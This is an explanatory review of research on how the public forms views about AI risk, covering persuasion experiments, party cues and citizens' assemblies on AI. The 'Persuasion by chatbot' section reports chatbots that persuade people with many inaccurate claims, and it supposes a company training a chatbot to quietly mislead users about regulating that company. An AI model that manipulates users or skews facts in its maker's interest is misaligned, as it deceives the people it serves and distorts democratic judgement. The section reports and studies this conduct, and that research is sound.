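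Some pollsters inform people before asking for their views. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, wrote a questionnaire that described the benefits of AI, then the concerns of developers, officials and workers' representatives, including the fear that hostile groups could use AI to take down energy grids. Respondents gave their views as they went along. Their answers are closer to considered judgements than answers given over the phone without preparation. But the results depend a lot on who writes the briefing, and a person filling in a questionnaire alone can't question an expert or hear a neighbour object.

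## Experiments on persuasion, framing and party loyalty

A pollster who briefs everyone on AI before asking for their views can't tell how much the briefing changed those views. Researchers can measure the change by briefing only some people, chosen at random, and comparing their answers with everyone else's. They can test the effect of a party's endorsement, a news story about extinction or a conversation with a chatbot in the same way. Such experiments are the best evidence on whether people respond to reasons about a disputed risk or mostly follow their group.

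### How a risk becomes a badge

An opinion about a technical risk can show others which side a person is on. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan spent years studying this. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagined an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Colleagues might shun either of them. Neither person's opinion will affect the climate, so each has more to lose by disagreeing with their colleagues than by being wrong about the science. Like Downs's voter, they have no reason to study the issue, but they also have a reason to avoid certain conclusions. If everyone forms beliefs this way, a society may fail to act on a danger that threatens all its members.

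Kahan traced the process to people's values and called it cultural cognition. People who prize individual freedom and accept social rank tend to admire business. They find it hard to believe that an industry is dangerous, partly because the danger would justify restricting it. People who prize equality and solidarity tend to distrust business, so they believe in the danger more readily. Most people then trust those who share their values, which makes each camp more uniform, until someone's view of the technology shows which camp they belong to.

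It is not obvious which political camp would adopt which view of AI. Conservatives might oppose rules for AI companies because they restrict business, or support them because AI may disrupt jobs and families that conservatives want to protect. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in Pew's polls until 2024, which the simplest version of Kahan's theory would not have predicted.

### The same information, opposite reactions

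In December 2006, more than 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Many scholars expected people to approve of it as they learned more, because the few who knew about it already did. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this on 1,862 people. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, one on possible benefits, such as cheaper energy and new treatments for disease, and one on possible dangers, such as particles that might harm people who breathe them in. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores for more favourable views.

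| Average score | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists who accept social rank | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarians who value solidarity | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information had almost no effect on the overall average, but it made the individualists clearly more favourable than the other cultural group. Without the information, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

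The effect was modest. The difference between the groups changed by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range, and the subgroups were small once Kahan and colleagues had divided the informed participants by values. Republicans and Democrats did not move apart significantly. The experiment is good evidence that balanced information can divide people, but not that it usually divides them by party.

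The experiment also cast doubt on the hope that learning about a technology makes people approve of it. Among people who had read only the definition, 81 per cent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But those familiar with nanotechnology also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. They were probably people who worry less in general and like to read about new technology. Similarly, if AI enthusiasts know more about AI than other people do, it doesn't follow that teaching everyone about AI would make them enthusiastic.

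Two later experiments tested ways of reducing the division. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) reported in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that people who read the arguments as the words of fictional experts tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. People's views converged when they saw experts with values like their own on both sides. An organiser of a debate on AI could therefore look for a business-minded conservative who fears catastrophe and an egalitarian who doubts it, as well as the more expected reverse pairing.

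Changing the message worked less well. Kahan and Rejeski described nanotechnology as a profitable way to clean up the environment, which they expected nobody to find threatening, but this did not bring the groups together. Messages about using nanotechnology against biological attacks or arsenic in drinking water made people think nanotechnology was more dangerous, apparently because their anxiety about those threats spread to the technology. An AI company that advertises its models as a defence against bioterrorism might have the same problem.

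### Does knowledge make the division worse?

In Kahan's study of climate change, a representative sample of 1,540 Americans rated the risk from 0 to 10 and took a test of scientific knowledge and numerical skill. Individualists gave an average rating of 3.15 and egalitarians 7.4. The disagreement was largest among the people with the best test scores, where it should have been smallest if ignorance were the cause. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among individualists (−0.12). Kahan and colleagues concluded that knowledgeable people are better at finding evidence for what their group already believes.

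The correlations are very weak, however. Each measure accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). The study was a survey, so it can't show that knowledge caused the wider division. People who know more science may follow the news more closely and know better what their side thinks.

Kahan and three colleagues therefore ran an experiment on what they called "motivated numeracy", described in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 people invented data on a skin cream or on gun control and asked what the data showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun problem:

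| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

In the gun control problem, crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control (223 out of 298) and in 84 per cent of those without it (107 out of 128), so the data favour gun control. Many people conclude that gun control increases crime because 223 is larger than 107. In Kahan's experiment, people who were good with numbers solved the skin cream problem more often than others did, but they did better on the gun control problem only when the correct answer suited their politics.

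This result became famous, but it has replicated badly. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) listed one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The original researchers had objected that some of the failures came from small or unrepresentative samples, and the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), from Kahan's research group, disputed whether one of the earliest failures was a convincing test. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, after one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was suitable. They tested five issues, including guns, immigration and taxes.

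People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side, which shows some bias. But people with more numerical skill did better whether or not the answer suited their side, and they were no more biased than others. On gun control, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, although this difference could be due to chance.

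The bias also depends on how hard the problem is. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people in Britain a similar puzzle about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Telling people how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it a lot. People seem to rely on their politics partly because the arithmetic is tiring. So there is little reason to fear that educating citizens about AI will make them more partisan, but it would help to give them statistics with the calculations already done.

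### When both sides move the same way

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Coppock analysed a large set of randomised experiments and found that opposed groups usually moved in the same direction when they received the same information. He found no case of arguments backfiring and leaving people more convinced of what they already thought, though many psychologists had once expected this. A typical article or video changed support for a policy by about five percentage points, and between a third and a half of the effect remained after ten days.

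In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats' support by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists, it raised Republicans' support by 0.52 and Democrats' by 0.29, though the increase among Democrats could have been due to chance.

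Encouragingly, Democrats did not become more hostile after reading a Republican's argument. But Republicans in the online sample liked the flat tax more to begin with and then moved twice as far toward it as Democrats did, so the gap between the parties grew by about 0.6 points even though both had moved in the same direction.

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion among political scientists, Diana Mutz asked how a society could ever reach consensus if everyone's opinions move in parallel. Andrew Little pointed out that people outside an experiment see different information, which could make their opinions diverge even if they all respond to it the same way. John Sides noted that Americans' opinions have diverged on many issues, although they moved together on gay rights and marijuana.

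Kahan's nanotechnology result conflicts with Coppock's less directly than it first seems to, because Kahan's participants read arguments on both sides. Each group could give more weight to one paragraph without either paragraph backfiring. Coppock's findings are stronger evidence against backlash because they come from many experiments on many issues. They give worried researchers and sceptics a reason to address people who disagree with them, though they don't suggest that one good argument will end the dispute.

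### What a party endorsement adds

Coppock excluded party cues because they can push the two sides in opposite directions. The classic experiments on party cues are about older disputes, not AI. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge a proposed welfare programme. Liberal students supported harsh cuts if they read that Democrats in Congress did, and conservative students supported generous benefits if they read that Republicans did. The students believed they had judged the programme on its content.

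An argument can persuade people even when they know their party's leader opposes it. In an experiment published in 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues. Sometimes participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposing view. The leader's view often had more influence than the argument, but it hardly weakened the argument's effect.

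If this applies to AI, a party fight could hide real persuasion. Suppose that 60 per cent of each party supports a safety law, and that a good argument adds 5 points in both. If Democratic leaders then endorse the law, Republican leaders oppose it, and support in each party moves 8 points towards its leaders' position, 73 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans would support it. A pollster would then see only a 16-point gap, although the argument had increased support in both parties.

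These numbers are invented. Party cues about AI could be stronger than cues about welfare, because most people know little about AI policy and have no settled view to defend, or weaker, because many voters trust neither party on AI. Since the effect of an argument fades within days, campaigners can't protect the public from a later party fight by explaining the issue once.

### Like-minded groups

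Discussion can also divide people when they talk only to others who agree with them. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens in small groups. The groups, some from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

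After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the division between the cities. Opinion within each city also became less varied, because the members of each group agreed more closely with one another.

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarisation. If six people all lean towards a treaty on global warming, most of the arguments they think of will favour it, so each member hears several new reasons for the treaty and few against. People also like to be seen as good members of their group, so someone with a milder view may move towards the others. Finding that others agree can also make people more confident, and confident people often take stronger positions.

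The effect is therefore most likely when members initially lean the same way, feel that they belong together and hear no good case for the other side. A safety team at an AI company, an investors' club and an online forum for people who fear extinction can all meet these conditions. Citizens' assemblies are designed to avoid them, with mixed membership, moderators and opposing experts. Schkade and colleagues studied a small sample of 63 people in two cities and had no mixed groups for comparison, but earlier psychologists had found the same tendency in many other groups.

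### Small chances of vast harm

Someone weighing up an AI catastrophe has to consider how likely it is and how bad it would be. People find both difficult.

Probability neglect is the tendency to react to how frightening an outcome is and largely ignore its odds. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The median rose sensibly with the odds, from $1 for a 1 per cent chance of the loss to $18 for a 99 per cent chance. They asked other students about a painful electric shock, and the median rose only from $7 for a 1 per cent chance to $10 for a 99 per cent chance.

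People also judge something to be more common if examples come to mind easily. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this availability, and tested it in 1973 by reading out lists of names. One list had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and another had the sexes reversed. When they asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Films about killer robots may likewise make an AI takeover seem more likely, or people may dismiss a takeover because the only examples they can think of are films.

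Insensitivity to scale has the opposite effect. In a survey experiment by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People probably imagined one helpless bird and chose an amount based on how that image made them feel.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) found something similar for extinction. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. When the researchers added that survivors would have a very long and much better future, about three-quarters thought so. Neither view is clearly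 a mistake, unlike the answers about birds, because people can reasonably disagree about how much future lives matter. But most people apparently don't think about those lives until someone mentions them.

These tendencies can push opinion in different directions. Frightened people may demand action against a tiny risk, while others may treat extinction as just another large disaster. Public worry is therefore a poor guide to the expected loss. A forum on AI could help by presenting the odds alongside more familiar ones and discussing separately how bad each outcome would be.

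### Do stories of extinction distract people?

Some researchers who study AI's present harms complain that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

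The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments are strong evidence that a reader can hold both worries at once. They can't show whether politicians and newspapers can give attention to both, because parliamentary time and newspaper space are limited.

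A longer encounter can change people's estimates considerably. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments during a conversation of about 35 minutes, before questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

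| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. After about an hour, those who knew only a little had also gained the most confidence in their answers.

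The "20 per cent" of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, too few to show that experts saw through arguments that impressed newcomers. Experts had also probably heard the arguments before, and someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change their estimate when they hear it again. The clearer result is that newcomers changed their estimates more, as we would expect if they were learning something. This does not show that what they learned was true, since a fluent sceptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction.

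The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Some may also have felt they should raise their answers after listening to the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. A fairer test would randomly assign people to hear Soares, a sceptic or both, and question them again a month later.

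### Do they move people to act?

Campaigners need people to act as well as worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction fail to make people act. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and have trouble caring about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations for AI.

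In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw 18 short messages, four at a time, and chose which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked higher among people aged 18 to 24 than in any other age group, but still came only fourth.

This is useful evidence about which messages people prefer, but it doesn't show whether those messages would get anyone to sign anything. People may also be wrong about what would move them. Since the method only ranks messages against one another, even the lowest-ranked message could persuade many people. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the problem may be that people find a superintelligence harder to picture than a bomb, rather than the scale of the disaster.

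Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce the danger of catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They accept that governments might instead adopt narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. The approach can also hinder deliberation. If campaigners talk about children because warnings about extinction don't persuade people, citizens may support a law without hearing its main purpose or being able to weigh it.

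### Persuasion by chatbot

People increasingly ask AI systems to explain political questions, and these will include questions about AI itself. Recent experiments show that chatbots can change minds at least as well as articles. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Conversations persuaded people more than written messages from the same models did, and a substantial part of the effect remained a month later.

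Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with claims of fact. The most persuasive version moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but nearly a third of its claims were inaccurate. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

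Persuasion had smaller effects when people had stronger loyalties. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

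The same ability can help people change their minds in response to evidence. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI model that gave them evidence against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Few experts have time to answer each person's objections, but a chatbot can do so for millions of people. A citizen confused by the dispute between researchers worried about AI and sceptics could ask a chatbot for the best case on each side and keep asking questions.

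The companies that build the chatbots have a stake in the answers. A company might want its chatbot to play dangers down, or to emphasise those that only large companies seem able to manage. A small change in which facts the chatbot mentions first could be enough to do this, even if the company never told it to lie. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, a question in which technology companies had an interest. Some of them used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, and this influenced both what they wrote and the opinion they gave afterwards.

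These experiments show that a company could train a chatbot to mislead people about AI risk, and that users might not notice. They don't show that any company has done so. Bias from a chatbot could also do more harm than bias from a newspaper columnist, because a large part of the electorate may talk privately with the same model. Many voters would then make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't cancel out.

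Researchers outside the AI companies can test whether a company's model sways people's views on regulating that company. They could randomly assign people to discuss an AI safety bill with models from several companies, then compare how much and in which direction each model changed their views. If one company's model consistently made people less willing to regulate that company, that would be a reason to investigate, although the model might have given them accurate information. A citizens' assembly could depend less on any one company by using several models and asking human experts from both sides of the debate to check the answers.

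## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

The organisers of mini-publics bring citizens together and give them information and time. Participants have to explain their views to people who disagree, which someone who reads a briefing or questions a chatbot alone never has to do. DemocracyNext, an organisation that supports such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 worldwide, and a few have dealt with AI.

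### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Fishkin wanted to find out what people would think after a good opportunity to study a subject, which an ordinary poll can't record. A typical poll has six steps:

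1. A polling firm questions a sample of the population.
2. The organisers invite some of these people to take part and keep others as a control group.
3. The participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside advisers have checked for balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in groups of about ten. A moderator keeps the discussion civil and encourages quiet members to speak.
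5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.
6. The participants answer the original questions again, and so does the control group.

The control group is important because people's answers can change without any deliberation. One example comes from a forum that Stanford ran in October 2023 for Meta, the company that owns Facebook, described by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Participants rated the proposal that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even if that person doesn't know. American participants' average support fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15 before rounding, but support in the control group also fell by about 0.37. If *T* is the participants' average, *C* is the control group's, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after, the effect of the forum is

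$$(T_2-T_1)-(C_2-C_1)=-0.97-(-0.37)=-0.60$$

So there was also a fall, almost two-fifths as large, among people who had not deliberated. They may have seen news about chatbots, or answering the first questionnaire may have made them think about the subject.

Members of a citizens' assembly are also chosen by lot, but they meet for longer, usually choose their own priorities and write recommendations. They can therefore propose a policy that was not on the original questionnaire. Because assemblies rarely have a control group, their organisers find it harder to show what the discussion changed.

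### America in One Room

The main test of whether deliberation reduces party division covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, but not AI. In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered voters to the Dallas area for a long weekend of discussion called America in One Room. A control group of 844 answered the same questions as the participants.

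In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) reported that participants moved a long way towards the centre on the proposals that had most divided the parties. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for government savings bonds for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Each party's supporters also felt more than 10 points warmer towards the other's on a 100-point scale. These two policy shifts are among the biggest reported, but they are many times larger than the five points or so by which a typical article or video shifted opinion in Coppock's experiments.

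When Schkade and colleagues had people in Colorado talk in like-minded groups, the groups moved further apart. The Dallas groups were mixed, and they had moderators, balanced briefings and rival experts. The Dallas experiment can't show which of these explains the different result, because every participant got all of them.

Less is known about how long the changes last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues compared participants with the control group again about a year later and found that they voted differently. The researchers attributed the difference to a lasting increase in political engagement. The weekend evidently had some long-term influence, but this doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats still agreed more about immigration. Participants had also gone home to the same news and party leaders as everyone else.

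America in One Room is good evidence that ordinary Americans can discuss their most bitter disputes and move closer together. It is weaker evidence about how they would deliberate on AI catastrophe, where the political parties start out less divided but experts disagree more. People writing a briefing on immigration can draw on decades of statistics, but for extinction they would have to explain why well-informed people's estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of 100.

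### What citizens said about AI

Five forums make up most of the evidence on AI:

| Forum | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should behave |
| Belgian panel, early 2024 | 60 | The European Union's approach to AI |
| Stanford's national poll, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | AI in decisions about work, housing and health care |
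| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | AI in Switzerland |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | What AI agents should do for users |

Participants in Meta's deliberative poll considered 38 proposals over a weekend. They mostly accepted a chatbot using their data as long as they knew about it and could stop it. Among Americans, opposition to the secret use of past conversations rose from 36 to 52 per cent, and support for using them if people knew and could delete their history rose from 67 to 78 per cent.

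On most questions, participants' opinions did not change much more than the control group's. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 questions in each country and found significant differences on 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about two in each country (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). So the forum clearly influenced opinion in Spain, but the evidence from the United States is weak. Chang and colleagues argue that an opinion people keep after hearing the counterarguments is also a considered judgement. That is fair, and it fits the principle that good deliberation need not change anyone's mind.

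Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a later forum that Stanford ran for Meta with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. These countries are usually missing from the evidence on AI, including most of the surveys and expert panels discussed earlier.

The Industry-Wide Forum was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight. Its partners were Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. According to Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to protect their privacy or ask for approval before finalising anything.

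Participants in the October 2025 poll discussed an actual law, the Colorado Consumer AI Act, including consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of those who develop and use decision-making systems, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. The Colorado group of 52 participants was very small for measuring opinion. Even in a perfect random sample of that size, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only a large shift in Colorado could be distinguished from chance.

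The AI centre of EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, convened 40 residents of the country's French-speaking region for four days. Its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists their 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by people, and a task force against cybercrime. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together, so that life would not become "all-AI".

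Many participants came to view AI more favourably. After Meta's forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States and from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view. In a deliberative poll summarised by Stanford CDDRL, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked people about AI in resettling refugees, in a welfare-to-work programme and in parole decisions. Support rose as participants learned about each use.

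Learning about AI does not necessarily make people less worried about it. Between Meta's two surveys, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60 to 71 per cent, so some may have become more positive about AI because they had tried it. People's views may also depend on which part of the subject they study. At the Harvard event with Nate Soares, where the subject was extinction, most newcomers who changed their estimates became more worried.

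### The question nobody asked

None of the five forums was about loss of control or existential catastrophe. The Colorado law covers systems that help decide who gets a job or a home, and does not cover generative AI such as chatbots. The companies behind the Industry-Wide Forum asked how much freedom an agent should have to act for its user, which is related to control, but the harms involved were on the scale of a mistaken payment. The Belgian panel's subject was broad enough to include catastrophe but was not specifically about it.

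The Swiss case is the most revealing because the members chose their own priorities. In the survey beforehand, 63 per cent of respondents said they were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59 per cent who were as concerned about jobs. In their preamble, the members call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its power to make decisions on its own. But they devoted one of their five issues to jobs and none to loss of control, and they did not explain in any of their 20 proposals how to impose such limits on advanced AI.

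There are several possible reasons. The members may have thought Switzerland could do little about systems built in California and China. They had to reduce eight groups of issues to five by the third day, and may have preferred problems they could picture. The speakers also influenced what the members thought about. The opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs and open models. Two members of parliament then discussed subjects such as digital sovereignty and data security.

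Successful deliberation on consumer questions therefore does not by itself show that citizens can deliberate well about catastrophic risks. People can judge from their own experience whether a chatbot should remember their conversations, and a company can reverse the decision if they dislike the result. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, and experts disagree about whether one could escape control. The existing forums show that citizens can learn about AI and discuss it respectfully, but nobody has yet shown that they can reach a stable judgement about an extreme danger whose probability is in dispute.

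ATask for a forum on AI catastrophe should suit what citizens can do. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires special knowledge, or responding to an emergency, which requires speed. They are better suited, it argues, to setting limits in advance and reviewing conduct afterwards. Members could decide, for example, how strong the evidence of safety must be before a company trains a more powerful system, and engineers would then judge whether a particular system met that standard. Citizens have as good a claim as engineers to set the standard, since it depends on whether people would rather risk allowing a dangerous system or blocking a safe one.

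### Who sets the agenda and chooses the experts?

A sponsor can influence the result without interfering in the discussion. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and the subject was chatbots. Participants could therefore tell the company how its products should behave, but they were not given a proposal on whether it should build more powerful ones. As a safeguard, Stanford usually has outsiders check the briefing. For the Industry-Wide Forum, these included two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology. This check can make the answers fairer, but it may happen too late to change what participants are asked.

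Participants are unlikely to notice what the organisers left out. The Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, yet the main speaker came from the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly and paid for part of it. One of the members' proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as one of the examples. The proposal may be sensible, and in the earlier survey 57 per cent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. But a critic of EPFL could reasonably ask whether members would have proposed the same thing at an assembly run by someone else.

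Choosing the experts would be even harder for a discussion of catastrophic risk. If the organisers give equal time to Yampolskiy and LeCun, critics may say this makes an unusual view look like half the field. If they choose speakers in proportion to expert opinion, they need to know that proportion, and survey results vary with who is asked and how. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 suggests a practical solution. Each camp could choose its own speakers and approve the summary of its own arguments, and members could also see the results of several expert surveys. Members would still have no way to tell who is right, but government ministers have the same problem.

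Organisers could also test how much their choices affect the outcome by running two assemblies at the same time, with different speakers, briefings and moderators. If both recommended independent safety tests but only one recommended a halt, lawmakers could have more confidence in the first recommendation than in the second. A second assembly would cost more, but the expense would be small compared with the harm a bad law on frontier AI could do.

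### Volunteers and refusers

Selection by lot is less random in practice than it sounds, because most people decline. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses and received 734 replies. Only 177 people, about 2.5 per cent of the number contacted, were interested and free on all four days. Of these volunteers, 49 per cent had a university-level education and 7 per cent placed themselves clearly on the right, compared with 44 per cent and 11 per cent of those who answered the survey.

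The organisers corrected part of this with a weighted lottery, which reduced the share of graduates among the final 40 to 37.5 per cent. They could not correct for traits they had not measured. People who find AI terrifying or dull may throw the invitation letter away, and weighting by age and education does not make up for their absence.

Meta's forum had a similar problem on a larger scale. The polling firm YouGov questioned more than 16,000 people who had already signed up to answer surveys, and fewer than one in ten of them deliberated. The participants and the control group both came from people who had expressed interest, which makes comparing them fairer. But only 39 per cent of those invited took part, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore exist because the participants were more willing to give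 up a weekend.

Defenders of mini-publics can answer that every political body consists of volunteers. Candidates for parliament are far more unusual than people who accept an invitation to discuss AI, and many citizens don't vote. This is a good defence of an assembly that gives advice, but it is less convincing for one that makes decisions, because people who declined the invitation can't vote its members out.

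### What sponsors changed

Decisions about AI are hard to trace to any of these forums. The clearest change at a company came from a 2023 exercise, not quite a deliberative poll, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and it was less biased than the standard model in some areas. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this project on respect for disability rights.

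This change was real but small. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, points out that Anthropic went back to using a small internal team and a few outside experts for the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input, but Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

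Meta has sponsored the most deliberation, but there is little public evidence that it changed what the company does. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted but no product that the company changed as a result. The 2023 forum had asked about romantic relationships with chatbots. Two years later, after press reports on Meta's internal rules for its AI, Alice Siu complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that a small group still made such rules "behind closed doors". Siu helped run Meta's forums, so she had good reason to mention any success she had seen. Meta may have used the results privately, but outsiders can't check that.

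Governments have a mixed record of acting on public deliberation. The Belgian panel first met in February 2024, two months after negotiators had reached a political agreement on the European Union's AI Act, so its members could hardly influence the law's main terms. In Colorado, a policy working group recommended changes to the state's AI law in March 2026, including clear notices to consumers and a division of liability between developers and the businesses that use their systems. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reports that the Colorado Technology Association, an industry body, took part and voted to move the plan forward. Stanford's participants had discussed the same subjects five months earlier, but this is not evidence that they influenced the recommendations, and the working group's members had a much more direct way to influence the law.

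Taiwan is the most encouraging case. Its digital ministry commissioned a series of "alignment assemblies" on AI, which Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* describes as a way to gather professional and public concerns and help the government write rules. In March 2024 the ministry invited people by text message to an online assembly on fraud, where about 450 people discussed what to do about scam advertisements, many of which used faked images of celebrities. In July the parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify their advertisers. Audrey Tang, who was the digital minister during the assembly, credits it with building support for the law. Fraud was already a major public grievance, so a similar law might have passed anyway. Still, the ministry had legal power, a bill to write and a question narrow enough to answer in an afternoon.

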